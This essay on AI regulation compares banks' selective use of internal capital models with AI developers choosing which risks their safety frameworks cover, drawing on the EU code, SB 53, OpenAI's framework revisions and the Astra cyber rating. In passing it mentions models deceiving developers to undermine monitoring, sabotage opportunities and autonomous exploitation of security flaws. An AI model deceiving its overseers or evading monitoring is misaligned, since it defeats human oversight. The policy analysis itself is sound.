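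Amodei argues that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", because one company that abandons it could endanger the public. Anthropic would also have to follow compulsory testing rules, but an established developer can pay for the tests more easily than a new competitor can. Anthropic's earlier proposal, from June 2026, would have exempted smaller firms by requiring tests only for models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, and only at companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending (Quartz, 2026).

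A draft federal law, the Great American AI Act, stays closer to California's approach. Large developers would write and publish their own frameworks, including thresholds for catastrophic risk. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes these requirements as very similar to those in the state laws. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, the draft would add a system of independent auditors, overseen by a federal agency.

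The AI Act, the state laws and Amodei's plan do not follow the banking model of granting permissions one risk at a time. Article 6 of the AI Act comes closest, because a provider can remove most of its duties through an assessment, but the provider makes that decision itself and for a particular system.

### Risks that are not on the list

Whoever writes the list has to decide what belongs on it, and the existing lists differ.

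| List | Weapons | Cyberattacks | Loss of control | Other risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | Yes | Yes | Harmful manipulation |
| California's SB 53 | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | If the model acts without meaningful human oversight | Yes | Serious crimes by a model without such oversight |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Biological | On critical infrastructure | Yes | AI that speeds up AI development |
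| Amodei, November 2026 | Biological | Yes | Yes | Other key national security risks |

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that such disagreements over definitions and scope can obstruct legislation even when they look small. They can also leave large gaps. A criminal who closely directs a model through a cyberattack would seem to fall outside the cyber part of California's definition, because the model then has human oversight. The EU code has no such restriction.

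Critics of a fixed list can also point out that it will miss dangers nobody foresaw. This has already happened in California, where SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk does not name the possibility of AI fully automating AI research, which could make capabilities grow very quickly. Barely a year after the law passed, Singer and colleagues wrote that the state would need to respond to that possibility.

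Risks that are on the list can also be hard to assess. *Declare and Justify* (2024) argues that evaluators have to consider every route by which a system could cause harm, including routes the system might find that they have not thought of. Experts may be able to anticipate how people would try to misuse a system, but this is much harder when the system itself is looking for the route. A broad entry such as "loss of control" at least obliges someone to keep looking for new routes, which a list of specific tests would not do.

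Letting developers choose which risks to self-assess would not solve the problem of unforeseen risks. A developer may well be the first to discover a new danger, but a risk missing from the rules has no default obligations, so *S* is zero and assessing the risk can only add to the developer's duties. A firm that selects risks to lighten its obligations will not choose to assess such a risk, however well it understands the danger.

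A better answer is to treat the list as a minimum. The EU code requires signatories to look for other systemic risks besides the four it names, and Amodei's reference to other national security risks would give government testers similar room. This gives signatories back some discretion, since they have to decide whether a new danger is serious enough to count. Outside testers and incident reports can help check that decision. *The Frontier Act* (2026), a bill from the office of Representative Lori Trahan, counts a model deceiving its developer to undermine monitoring as a critical safety incident if this materially increases catastrophic risk. A regulator that learned of such a case could add a risk to the list for every developer, though reporting would miss any danger that had not yet caused a recognisable incident.

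A new risk also needs a default treatment until the regulator updates the list. Under the IRB rules, an asset for which the Basel Committee has specified no treatment generally gets a risk weight of 100 per cent, so a bank cannot usually avoid holding capital by finding an asset the rules don't cover. A similar rule for AI might require a developer to report any serious danger outside the list and to delay release for a fixed period while the regulator decides what to do.

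## Whether banks have chosen selectively to cut their requirements

Defenders of full use expect banks to model the loans that lower their requirements, while defenders of choice by class expect them to model the loans for which they have good data. For years after 2007, many banks modelled only part of their lending, so researchers could study which loans they chose. The portfolios that banks modelled first lowered their requirements the most, but it is much harder to show that banks started with them for that reason.

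### Coverage and capital at 386 banks

The most direct study is by Schlam and Woyand, who followed 386 large banks in fifteen European countries and the United States from 2007 to 2016, for a total of 3,639 bank-years (one bank observed in one year). About 170 of the banks used the IRB approach at some point, and 216 stayed on the standardised approach throughout. Schlam and Woyand collected the coverage ratios by hand from annual reports and from the risk reports banks must publish.

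Banks with models used them for 73 per cent of their loans on average, with averages of 85 per cent in the Netherlands and 50 per cent in Spain. Coverage rose from 66 per cent in 2007 to 77 per cent in 2016, partly because newer adopters started with high coverage. Even in 2016, the average bank with models kept nearly a quarter of its loans on the standardised approach, although supervisors usually allowed only about five years for a full roll-out. Risk.net's *IRB reliance peaks at over 90% for some lenders* reported that European banks' use of models still ranged from marginal to almost total shortly before the new rules took effect in 2025.

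Schlam and Woyand compared coverage with RWA density, which is a bank's risk-weighted assets divided by its total assets. A bank with £100 billion of assets and £50 billion of risk-weighted assets has a density of 50 per cent, about the average in the sample. A bank with a lower density needs less capital for each pound of assets.

Safer banks may be more willing to extend their models and would have low densities anyway, so simply comparing banks with high and low coverage would be misleading. Schlam and Woyand therefore adjusted for size, profits, type of business, the share of assets in loans and the state of the economy, as well as each bank's density in the previous year, since density changes slowly. They also used a method called system GMM, which predicts a bank's present coverage from its past coverage. An unexpected change in risk this year cannot have influenced what the bank decided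 several years ago. The method reduces the problem but does not remove it, because banks plan their roll-outs years ahead.

### Where the savings ran out

In a smoothed plot of the data, density fell as coverage rose to about 60 per cent and then levelled off. Schlam and Woyand therefore fitted a line that could change slope at that point. Below 60 per cent, density fell by 0.076 points for each extra percentage point of coverage. Above it, the slope was 0.206 higher, so density rose by 0.130 points for each extra percentage point.

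For a bank with £100 billion of assets, going from no models to 60 per cent coverage would remove about £4.6 billion of risk-weighted assets, or £365 million of capital at 8 per cent. Going from 60 to 100 per cent would add £5.2 billion, or £416 million of capital. Full coverage would therefore leave the bank's requirement slightly higher than using no models, much as it raises the requirement of the bank with three portfolios from 300 to 305. These are single-year effects. Because each year's density depends heavily on the previous year's, the estimates imply that both effects would eventually be about five times as large.

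Schlam and Woyand also put the break at 50 and at 70 per cent, and found the same fall followed by a rise. In another version they fitted a smooth curve. If *c* is the coverage ratio in per cent, the curve has the form

density = *a* + *bc* + *dc*²,

where *a* stands for everything else that affects density. When *b* is negative and *d* is positive, density falls until *c* = −*b*/(2*d*) and rises after that. For the whole sample, *b* is −0.180 and *d* is 0.00188, so the turning point is 0.180/0.00376, or about 48 per cent. For banks already using models, *b* is −0.436 and *d* is 0.00278, which puts it at about 78 per cent.

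As a check, Schlam and Woyand used a simpler method that compares each bank with itself over time. The table gives the turning points from both sets of estimates.

| Banks included | System GMM | Each bank compared with itself |
|---|---|---|
| All banks | 48% | 64% |
| European banks only | 62%, but the bend is not significant | 91% |
| Banks using models | 78% | None below 100%, and the bend is not significant |
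| Banks with coverage between 0 and 100% | 78% | None below 100%, and the bend is not significant |

The turning point varies widely between rows, so neither 48 nor 60 per cent is a reliable estimate of the level at which further modelling stops lowering density. Even the 78 per cent figure for banks already using models depends on a bend that is significant only at the 10 per cent level. When Schlam and Woyand compared these banks with themselves over time, each extra point of coverage lowered density by about 0.14 points, and there was no clear sign that later portfolios lowered it less than earlier ones.

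The American banks may account for part of the rise at the end. They had to switch all their loans at once, so they could not choose which portfolios to switch first, but they still affect where the line ends. Without them, the bend is no longer significant under the main method, though it is significant when each European bank is compared with itself. Schlam and Woyand report the version with a break at 60 per cent only for the full sample.

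The initial fall is better supported, but it is little evidence of the order in which banks added portfolios. New adopters started with about 60 per cent coverage on average, since several supervisors required roughly 50 per cent for entry, and nine-tenths of the observations for banks with models lie above 44 per cent. Most of the fall therefore reflects the difference between having no models and having a large first batch. A bank could have chosen that batch to save capital, but the data do not show banks choosing one portfolio at a time.

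The Bundesbank's *Banks' internal credit risk models* (2023), a short summary by the same two economists, is more cautious. It states that later steps often reduced requirements only slightly or not at all, and gives selection as "one explanation". The evidence supports this version better than the claim that the last portfolios raise requirements. Even so, a bank that must pay for each new model has little reason to continue once the savings are small.

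### Banks that stalled

If banks were selecting, some should have modelled their best portfolios and then slowed down. Schlam and Woyand identified 45 slow adopters, about a quarter of the banks with models. A bank counted as slow if, in at least two years, its coverage grew by no more than a set limit. The limit was 10 percentage points a year for banks with coverage of up to 50 per cent, 8 points for those between 50 and 60 per cent, and 6 points for those between 60 and 70 per cent.

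They compared these banks with faster ones that had been about as likely to be slow, judging by characteristics such as size, profits and country. They tried seven ways of choosing and weighting the comparison banks. The slow banks' costs grew more slowly in all seven, and the difference was significant in five. When they matched each observation of a slow bank with the five most similar observations of faster banks, the slow banks' annual cost growth was 8.6 percentage points lower.

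The slow banks also did better on capital, with their risk-weighted assets falling faster in all seven comparisons. The difference was significant in four, though in two of those only at the 10 per cent level. With five matches, it was about 3 percentage points a year. Under Schlam and Woyand's stricter definition of a slow bank, the cost difference was significant in six comparisons and the capital difference in all seven.

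A bank that models its most rewarding portfolios and then stops would show lower cost growth and faster-falling requirements, so this is some evidence of selection. But the slow banks had more to gain from the start, because their average density before they adopted models was 58 per cent, against 53 per cent for the others. The cost figures are also rough, because they cover a bank's general spending on consultants, lawyers and computer systems, not just spending on models. A bank cutting back for unrelated reasons would also have had low cost growth, and might have postponed its models for the same reasons.

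The slow banks were larger than the others, which is evidence against the idea that they could not afford to continue. But a large bank may have more subsidiaries and older computer systems to deal with. Even if selection explains the stalled roll-outs, most banks with models did not stall, or at least not enough to count as slow.

### Two other explanations

Schlam and Woyand accept that they cannot rule out other reasons for slow roll-outs. The remaining portfolios may have been hard to model, or supervisors may have refused to approve the models.

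A bank with few defaults in a portfolio may leave it until last because it lacks the data to model it. When it does build a model, its supervisor may insist on cautious estimates, which would shrink the reduction in its capital requirement or turn it into an increase. The order in which the bank modelled its portfolios would then look just like deliberate selection, even if the bank had never considered its capital requirement.

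A refusal by the supervisor is even stronger evidence against selection, because the bank must have applied to model the loans. If supervisors rejected models that gave implausibly low figures, the loans left on the standardised approach would include some that the bank was keen to model. Coverage can also change without any decision about models. If a bank has £60 billion of modelled loans and £40 billion of others, and it sells half of the others, its coverage rises from 60 to 75 per cent.

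It is hard to tell whether a bank starts with mortgages to lower its capital requirements or because it has the best data on them. GlobalCapital's *CYBG's IRB boost shows how UK big banks benefit* describes the IRB approval that CYBG, owner of Clydesdale Bank and Yorkshire Bank, received for its mortgages and business loans. Its risk-weighted assets fell by about £4.5 billion for mortgages and about £800 million for business loans. CYBG had approval for both, so this is not evidence of selection. But if it had been able to do only one at a time, it would have had good reason to start with mortgages, which accounted for 85 per cent of the reduction and usually have the best data.

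### Data that could settle the motive

Researchers would need each portfolio's requirement under the standardised approach, a reasonable estimate of its requirement under a model, and the number of defaults on record. A coverage ratio for the whole bank combines all the portfolios, so it doesn't provide this detail. Researchers would also need to know when the bank applied for permission and whether the supervisor refused it.

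They could then check the portfolios for which the explanations make different predictions.

| | Bank has enough data | Bank has too little data |
|---|---|---|
| A model would lower the requirement | Both explanations predict that the bank models it early | A bank seeking capital savings tries to model it anyway, while a bank guided by its data waits |
| A model would raise the requirement | A bank seeking capital savings leaves it out, while a bank guided by its data models it | Both explanations predict that the bank leaves it out |

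The most useful case is a portfolio with plenty of data for which a model would produce a higher capital requirement than the standardised approach. If banks regularly left such portfolios on the standardised approach when they had not been refused permission to use a model, lack of data could not explain the choice. The cost of a model could still explain it for small portfolios, so researchers would have to compare portfolios of similar size.

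The hard part is finding out what a model would show for a portfolio that nobody has modelled. Researchers could use other banks' models of similar loans, as British regulators did for cancellable credit lines. From 2027, banks will also supply estimates for the classes they want to leave out, under the British 95 per cent test, but they will have a reason to keep those estimates low.

Requests to drop models under the EU's transitional rules may provide a better test. A bank that returns an exposure class to the standardised approach already had an approved model for it, so neither a supervisor's refusal nor an initial lack of data can explain the decision. The supervisor also knows the capital requirement under both approaches. If banks mostly returned the classes where the model gave the higher requirement, that would be strong evidence of selection, unless those models were unusually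 expensive to maintain.

New adopters in the EU should also be more informative than those in the older data. Marino (2025), a Bank of Italy supervisor, notes in the presentation *L'evoluzione della normativa sui modelli interni* that the 50 per cent coverage requirement has gone, so a bank can begin with a single class. Researchers will be able to see which one it picks.

### Studies of what banks put under models

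Researchers noticed the importance of coverage before Schlam and Woyand collected their data. In *Inside the labyrinth of Basel risk-weighted assets*, Cannata, Casellina and Guidi (2012) examined why banks with similar assets reported such different risk-weighted assets. In a sample of 36 European banks, the share of exposures on the standardised approach explained a large part of the differences. The consultancy Finadium stresses in a summary that such differences, which many people had taken as a sign that banks were manipulating their figures, are not in themselves evidence of gaming. An investment bank and a retail bank, for example, face different risks.

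Bruno, Nocera and Resti (2015) also used coverage to explain differences in density. Schlam and Woyand read these results as an early sign that a phased roll-out leaves banks room to act strategically. Neither study shows that banks did so, because coverage would affect density regardless of why a bank's coverage was high or low.

Ferri and Pesic (2017), in *Bank regulatory arbitrage via risk weighted assets dispersion*, tried to separate the effect of extending models to more loans from the effect of manipulating them. They studied 239 European banks from 2007 to 2013. Most earlier work had divided risk-weighted assets by total assets, as Schlam and Woyand later did. Ferri and Pesic argue that this ratio can make a bank appear to be manipulating its models when it has only moved more loans onto approved ones. They instead divided by exposure at default, the amount borrowers would owe if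 they defaulted, which they say accounts for such moves.

Ferri and Pesic still found manipulation. Banks appeared to use their models to lower their risk weights, and the effect was stronger at banks that estimated all the inputs themselves than at those that estimated only some of them under the foundation approach. This bias was in addition to any savings from the roll-out. Ferri and Pesic correctly call the roll-out savings lawful, but they can still leave a bank with too little capital, as in the example of the bank with three portfolios.

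Biased estimates can also hide selection, because a bank that can understate its risks, as the banks studied by Behn and colleagues apparently did, has a reason to model more portfolios. When each model costs 10, the bank with three portfolios leaves its car loans on the standardised approach, where the requirement is 100, because a modelled requirement of 95 would bring the total to 105. If it can understate the risk enough to cut the modelled requirement to 85, the total falls to 95, so it builds the model. Its coverage goes up, and a supervisor might take that as a sign of good faith.

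The clearest evidence that savings influence the choice itself concerns interest-rate risk. Customers can withdraw many deposits at any time but often leave them for years, so a bank needs to estimate how long the deposits will stay to know how much a change in interest rates could cost it. Dal Borgo (2022), whose results Schlam and Woyand summarise, studied banks that could use their own model for this estimate. They chose to do so if it saved capital, after allowing for the cost of adopting the model. A bank that pays the smaller of *S* and *M* + *c* would behave the same way.

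Dal Borgo's result makes it hard to argue that banks decide where to use models without regard to capital. But it concerns deposits, so it does not show how often banks selected among loan portfolios. The savings may also have been deserved, if the standard treatment was too strict for the banks that left it.

### Risk weights and the market's view of risk

A selective bank's total requirement should be a poor guide to its risk, because it combines accurate figures for some loans with default figures that understate the risk of others. Bruno, Corielli and colleagues (2026) partially test this in *The Informational Content of Bank Risk Weights*. They collected the share of exposures assessed with models at 43 large European banks from 2008 to 2014, and compared each bank's RWA density with the volatility of its assets, inferred from share prices. If density reflected risk, it should have been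 higher at banks whose assets investors considered riskier.

For the average bank, the two measures were not significantly related. Among banks with models, density was higher when the market judged assets to be riskier. This relationship was significant at the 10 per cent level only when models covered more than about 43 per cent of exposures, and it seemed to strengthen as coverage rose.

This suggests that wide coverage makes capital requirements more informative, as defenders of full use would expect. But the threshold of 43 per cent is weak evidence, because just under 90 per cent of the observations were above it and Bruno and colleagues had little data on banks below it. The term that measures whether the connection strengthens with coverage was also not statistically significant on its own.

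The kind of loan mattered more than the total coverage. The connection became stronger when banks used the full IRB approach for more of their company loans, and weaker when they used models for more of their retail loans. Companies vary widely, so a bank's own knowledge of them adds more to a fixed rule. If this is right, consultants who advise small banks to model only retail lending are steering them to the loans where models add the least information about risk, although this may save them the most capital.

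Bruno and colleagues also confirm how much banks can gain by using models. After adjusting for size and types of assets, they estimate a density of about 42 per cent for banks with models and about 58 per cent for those without. Among banks with models, those with wider coverage had even lower densities.

Banks short of capital have the strongest reason to lower their requirements, by selection or by bias. If they had done so more than other banks, their densities should have followed the market's view of risk less closely. Bruno and colleagues found no sign of this among banks with models that had low capital ratios in 2008, and no sign that the link between densities and the market's view weakened during the financial crisis. This weighs against the worst fears about models, but the study covered so few banks that it could easily have missed a moderate difference.

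The same banks did fairly well in the 2014 European stress test, which estimated how much capital each bank would have left after a severe recession. Those using models were less likely to fall short, and their shortfalls tended to be smaller. But the test measured capital against risk-weighted assets, so a bank that had lowered its risk weights started with a better ratio, which makes these results less reassuring.

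### Whether wider use makes banks better at managing risk

The case for full use would be stronger if it improved how banks manage risk, because that benefit would remain even if no bank cherry-picked. Schlam and Woyand studied banks that already used models. A rise of 10 percentage points in coverage was associated with a fall in the share of loans that were bad of about 0.4 points under their main method, and 0.2 points when they compared each bank with itself over time. The average share in the sample was about 5.6 per cent, so a bank at that average that went from 70 to 90 per cent coverage might lower its share to around 5 per cent.

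They also measured how well banks foresaw their losses by taking a bank's bad loans in one year and subtracting what it had set aside for losses the year before, both as shares of its loans. A smaller gap suggests the bank saw its losses coming. The gap shrank as coverage rose, and this result was more clearly significant than the one for bad loans.

These two benefits largely overlap because the measures behind them are almost the same, with a correlation of 0.95. Banks set aside little in a single year compared with their stock of bad loans, so the gap between the two consists mostly of the bad loans. A bank whose loans improved for any reason would therefore also appear to have become better at predicting losses.

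The loans may also have improved for reasons unrelated to models. Well-managed banks find it easier to win approval. Banks that later received permission to use models had a bad-loan ratio of 3.2 per cent before they started using them, compared with 5.9 per cent at banks that never received permission. Supervisors may also have let the better-run banks extend their models faster. Schlam and Woyand's methods allow for some of this, and the result holds when they use coverage from the year before. But the effect on bad loans is not significant in some periods, for instance when the data start in 2011 or cover only 2014 to 2016.

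Practitioners' accounts are mixed. In *Exploring internal ratings based models* (2026), a survey by the accounting and consulting firm Grant Thornton, 44 per cent of firms said their models mainly served to comply with regulation. A model that a bank uses only to satisfy its supervisor is unlikely to change whom the bank lends to. This gives a reason to expect a modest effect, but it does not refute the statistical result, because a bank may collect better data for compliance and then find other uses for it.

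Even if the effect is real, it does not settle whether banks should have to model every class. According to the Bundesbank summary, choice by class may reduce the benefit at banks that would otherwise have modelled everything, but it also makes it easier for banks on the standardised approach to start using models. Cucinelli and colleagues (2018), whom Schlam and Woyand cite, found that loan quality worsened less after the financial crisis at banks with models than at banks without them. If the models caused this, a rule that brings in many new banks with partial coverage could improve risk management more than one that makes a few banks complete their roll-outs. How many banks would join is unknown, because the rules did not officially let a bank stop at partial coverage during the decade that Schlam and Woyand studied.

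## Whether AI developers already choose selectively

AI developers have a much shorter record than banks, but they have already faced some similar choices. From July 2025 a company could sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models in full, in part or not at all. Developers also decide which dangers to cover in their own safety policies and how to rate their models against them. Some of these decisions look selective, but in others a developer reported a high risk and took on stricter duties as a result.

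### Signing part of the EU code

The code's chapters on transparency and copyright apply to every provider of a general-purpose model, while its third chapter, on safety and security, applies only to the few whose models are advanced enough to pose systemic risks. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies as signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. It lists xAI separately because xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta is not on the list.

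According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025), a company that does not sign a chapter of the code must report its own measures to the AI Office and explain how they satisfy the law, for instance with a gap analysis that compares them with the code's measures. It can also expect more requests for information and for access to test its models. If a company does sign, the Commission mainly checks that it follows the code.

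The code is similar to the standardised approach in that it is a ready-made set of measures, and a company that doesn't sign it relies on its own. The gap analysis resembles the British 95 per cent test because in both, a company compares its own approach with the one it turned down. But the Commission offers the analysis only as an example and doesn't limit how large the gap may be.

The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* reported that xAI, when announcing its decision to sign only that chapter, said it supported AI safety but objected to other parts of the code and called the copyright provisions an over-reach. xAI probably declined the other two chapters because it expected them to require more than it wanted to give. A lack of data or methods cannot explain the choice, since writing a copyright policy and filling in a documentation form take no difficult science,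 whereas the chapter xAI did sign covers risks that nobody yet measures well. It is less clear whether xAI ended up with lighter duties, because it now has to prove that its own measures are good enough. A safety regulator would worry more about a company that signed the copyright and documentation chapters but left out the one on catastrophic risks.

Meta's reasons were more general. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainties and included measures "which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025). But Meta did not pick among risks. It refused all three chapters, although MLex's *Meta won't sign EU AI Act code of practice* noted that the Commission had already made clear a company could opt out of single chapters. Like a bank that uses its own models for everything, Meta has to defend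 its own approach in every area the code covers.

For the first year, neither company had much to fear from using weak alternatives, because the Commission could not enforce these rules until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, run its own evaluations of a model and request corrective measures, according to Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026). Signing also carried little risk at first, because the AI Office had promised to treat companies that had not implemented everything immediately as acting in good faith. Unlike a bank with an approved model, a signatory can also withdraw at any time.

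In July 2026, five days before the EU's rules on labelling AI-generated content took effect, Meta signed the code that supports them. PPC Land's *Meta faces 3% turnover fines in 5 days* (2026) explains that this does not reverse Meta's earlier refusal to sign a different code, since the two cover separate obligations. Companies that break the labelling rules risk fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, which gave Meta a good reason to take the recognised route to compliance. Meta had also been working on labels since early 2024, so this code may have required less change than the one it refused.

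*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, even though both were signatories.

### What company frameworks leave out

The safety frameworks that California now requires large developers to publish began as voluntary promises. If a company left a risk out, its framework required nothing for that risk, so leaving it out could only save the company effort. If companies choose selectively, the evidence should therefore be in which risks they leave out or remove.

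OpenAI has made the best-documented removal. It revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. In May 2026 it published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to show how it meets California and EU requirements.

| Risk | Preparedness Framework, 2023 | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked | Tracked | Covered |
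| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Tracked | Research only | Covered |
| Cyberattacks | Tracked | Tracked | Covered |
| Autonomy and loss of control | Tracked | Self-improvement tracked, the rest research only | Covered |
| Persuasion or manipulation | Tracked | Removed | Covered |

In the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a tracked category has thresholds that trigger safeguards. A research category has no thresholds yet, because OpenAI is still working out how the harm might happen and how to test for it. Persuasion is in neither group. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company will instead handle persuasion through its rules for model behavior, restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse such as influence operations. None of these measures requires OpenAI to withhold a model that is too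 persuasive.

The timing suggests that removing the persuasion category lowered OpenAI's obligations. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI had said under the earlier framework that it would not release a model that presented more than a "medium" risk. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that OpenAI's recent models had already reached medium for persuasion, so the earlier framework would have blocked the release of a model rated one level higher. OpenAI removed the category before any model reached that level. The effect may have been modest, though, because the same revision allowed OpenAI to release a model rated "High" in a tracked category if its safeguards were good enough.

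OpenAI also gave a principled reason for its choice of categories. It tracks a risk only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. It did not say in the announcement which of these tests persuasion failed. Persuasion is very unlikely to have failed the measurability test, since OpenAI had been rating its models for it. It more likely failed the last test, because a campaign to change people's minds usually works slowly and opponents can respond.

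That could justify removing persuasion from the tracked categories, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI kept no research category for it. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, makes this objection. A research category would have taken little effort and kept someone working on better tests. The critique also notes that other developers' frameworks had no persuasion category at the time. Removing the category made OpenAI's framework less strict than before, but brought it in line with its competitors' on this point.

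Five months later, Google DeepMind (2025) did the opposite and added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. The threshold covers models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour on a large scale in high-stakes settings. The company said the addition built on its own research into how AI systems manipulate people. If one leading developer could write a usable threshold by September, a lack of method is a weak excuse for another that had dropped the subject in April.

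The law may have mattered more than the research. Between the two decisions, Google and OpenAI both signed the EU code, which covers harmful manipulation. By May 2026, OpenAI had included harmful manipulation in its new *Frontier Governance Framework*, whose contents list shows a set of risk tiers for it (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI also brought back nuclear and radiological risks, which it had downgraded to research. Its list of risks for regulators is now longer than the one in its own Preparedness Framework, which it still calls the foundation of its approach.

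The remaining frameworks cover mostly the same risks. Meta's first one, from February 2025, covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. The framework xAI published that August covered the same areas and loss of control. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic's version 3.0, from February 2026, has a threshold for a model that gets "high-stakes sabotage opportunities". *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) reports that companies and researchers commonly group catastrophic risks into weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour. These areas also have the most developed tests, so companies may agree on them because they assess what they can measure, or because each copied the others and added only what it had to.

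A framework also reveals little about how much testing a company does. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, had outside experts grade seven developers for its *AI Safety Index* in July 2025, using 33 indicators based largely on public documents and the companies' answers to a survey. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported substantive tests for abilities linked to large-scale harms such as bioterrorism or cyberterrorism. Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Zhipu AI did not. Lack of a method was not the whole reason, since three companies had shown that such tests were possible, although a smaller developer may have lacked the specialists. The index could not count undisclosed tests. It also predates most of the legal duties, so it is better evidence of what companies did voluntarily than of what they do now.

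Comparing which risk categories developers cover can miss more important choices. Delaney and colleagues observe that California's and New York's laws require a developer to follow its own plan but set no minimum standard for it. Martino Lena makes a similar point about the EU, where developers decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and do not have to disclose these as decisions. A developer that covers every listed risk can therefore still be lenient on one, for instance by ending its tests early.

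OpenAI's 2025 framework also lets OpenAI adjust its own requirements when another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have really changed. It must also announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and stay more protective than the other developer. OpenAI itself decides whether it has met these conditions. A bank with the same freedom could return to the standardised approach whenever a competitor's capital requirement fell.

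### Ratings that brought stricter duties

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that Astra, a model it was still developing, had reached the "Critical" level for cyber risk, the highest in its framework. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company paused some work and slowed the model down. On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the rating, which it had never given a model before. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the rating means that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

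This is strong evidence against simple selection. Astra is like a loan portfolio with plenty of data for which using a model would raise the capital requirement. OpenAI had good tests and reported the result even though it was bad for the company. It did so in cyber, which was probably its most burdensome category. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, notes that only cyber could trigger safeguards against a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues aims its developer did not intend.

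The rating was burdensome because a Critical rating requires safeguards while a model is still in development, whereas a High rating requires them only before release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes work to secure its research systems, monitor models' written reasoning and improve alignment. OpenAI attributed this work partly to the early evidence on Astra and partly to a security incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, the new monitoring added about 20 per cent to computing costs.

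But OpenAI also decided what the rating would require it to do. The 2025 commentary had noted that OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond to Critical abilities, and in August 2026 the company was rewriting the framework while it assessed the model. It published Astra's system card on 3 September. Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*, reported the release the next day, about a month after the pause. At the end of September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* still described early guidelines for safeguards during training and a framework in progress. OpenAI's position resembles that of a bank that honestly reports a high chance of default and then writes the formula that turns it into a capital requirement. The bank's honesty is worth something, but it does not show that the bank would have been as frank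 if someone else had written the formula.

OpenAI later gave GPT-6.2 Astra the same rating, and outside tests have supported both ratings. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that each model broke into the Institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, which the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never done. A real attack would be harder because the Institute had switched off the models' safeguards, the network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Even so, a lower rating would have been difficult to defend.

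The prospect of such tests may have encouraged OpenAI to be candid. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes outside evaluations of the model's alignment by the same Institute and by Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception. A developer that expects government experts to examine its model gains little by understating an ability they can quickly demonstrate. Unlike a high rating for persuasion, a Critical rating for cyber also shows customers that the model is unusually capable. These motives do not make the rating less accurate, but they would be weaker for a risk that is hard to test and whose rating has no commercial value.

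Anthropic's rating of Claude Opus 5.5 for weapons risk is a similar case. In *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), Anthropic treated the model as having reached the lower of its two thresholds for chemical and biological risk, which concerns help with known weapons, but not the higher one, which concerns novel weapons. This rating brought stricter duties than no rating would have, but probably few that Anthropic didn't already have. Gomez and colleagues report that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had crossed similar thresholds by 2025, and that both companies had responded with stronger protections. Once a company has built those protections, applying them to the next model takes little extra work, so the first decision to build them is better evidence of good faith than later decisions to apply them. A decision that a model had crossed the higher threshold would be a harder test of good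 faith.

Anthropic gave up more with Claude Mythos Preview. Staff had an early version from 24 February 2026, and in April the company released the model to a small group of cybersecurity partners. Delaney and colleagues report that Anthropic did not plan to sell it generally, because its ability to find and exploit unknown flaws could speed up attacks on major operating systems and browsers. Anthropic presumably lost revenue as a result. But developers can have other reasons to keep a model to themselves. Delaney and colleagues expect companies to become more reluctant to release models that speed up AI research, because releasing them would help competitors.

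OpenAI's first announcement about Astra also describes a stricter response to missing evidence than that of British banking rules, which let a bank keep the default for loans it cannot model. OpenAI could not yet tell whether Astra had reached the Critical level, and it slowed down while it found out. If developers did this consistently, they could no longer use a lack of data as an excuse for lighter duties. So far they have done it mainly for weapons and cyberattacks, where they have thresholds to apply.

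### How well voluntary choices predict regulated ones

Among the large American developers, five signed the whole EU code, one signed part of it and one refused. This small sample suggests that most companies will not pick and choose merely because the rules allow it. However, signing placed little burden on companies in 2025, when enforcement was a year away, and a company that gained nothing by opting out had no reason to annoy the Commission.

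OpenAI's two lists may be a better guide. OpenAI removed persuasion and downgraded nuclear and radiological risks when it could choose, then covered them again once the code listed them. If OpenAI responds the same way under a permission scheme, its coverage will depend more on the regulator's list than on its own view of the dangers. However, understanding of manipulation also improved between 2025 and 2026, so OpenAI might have restored that category without the code.

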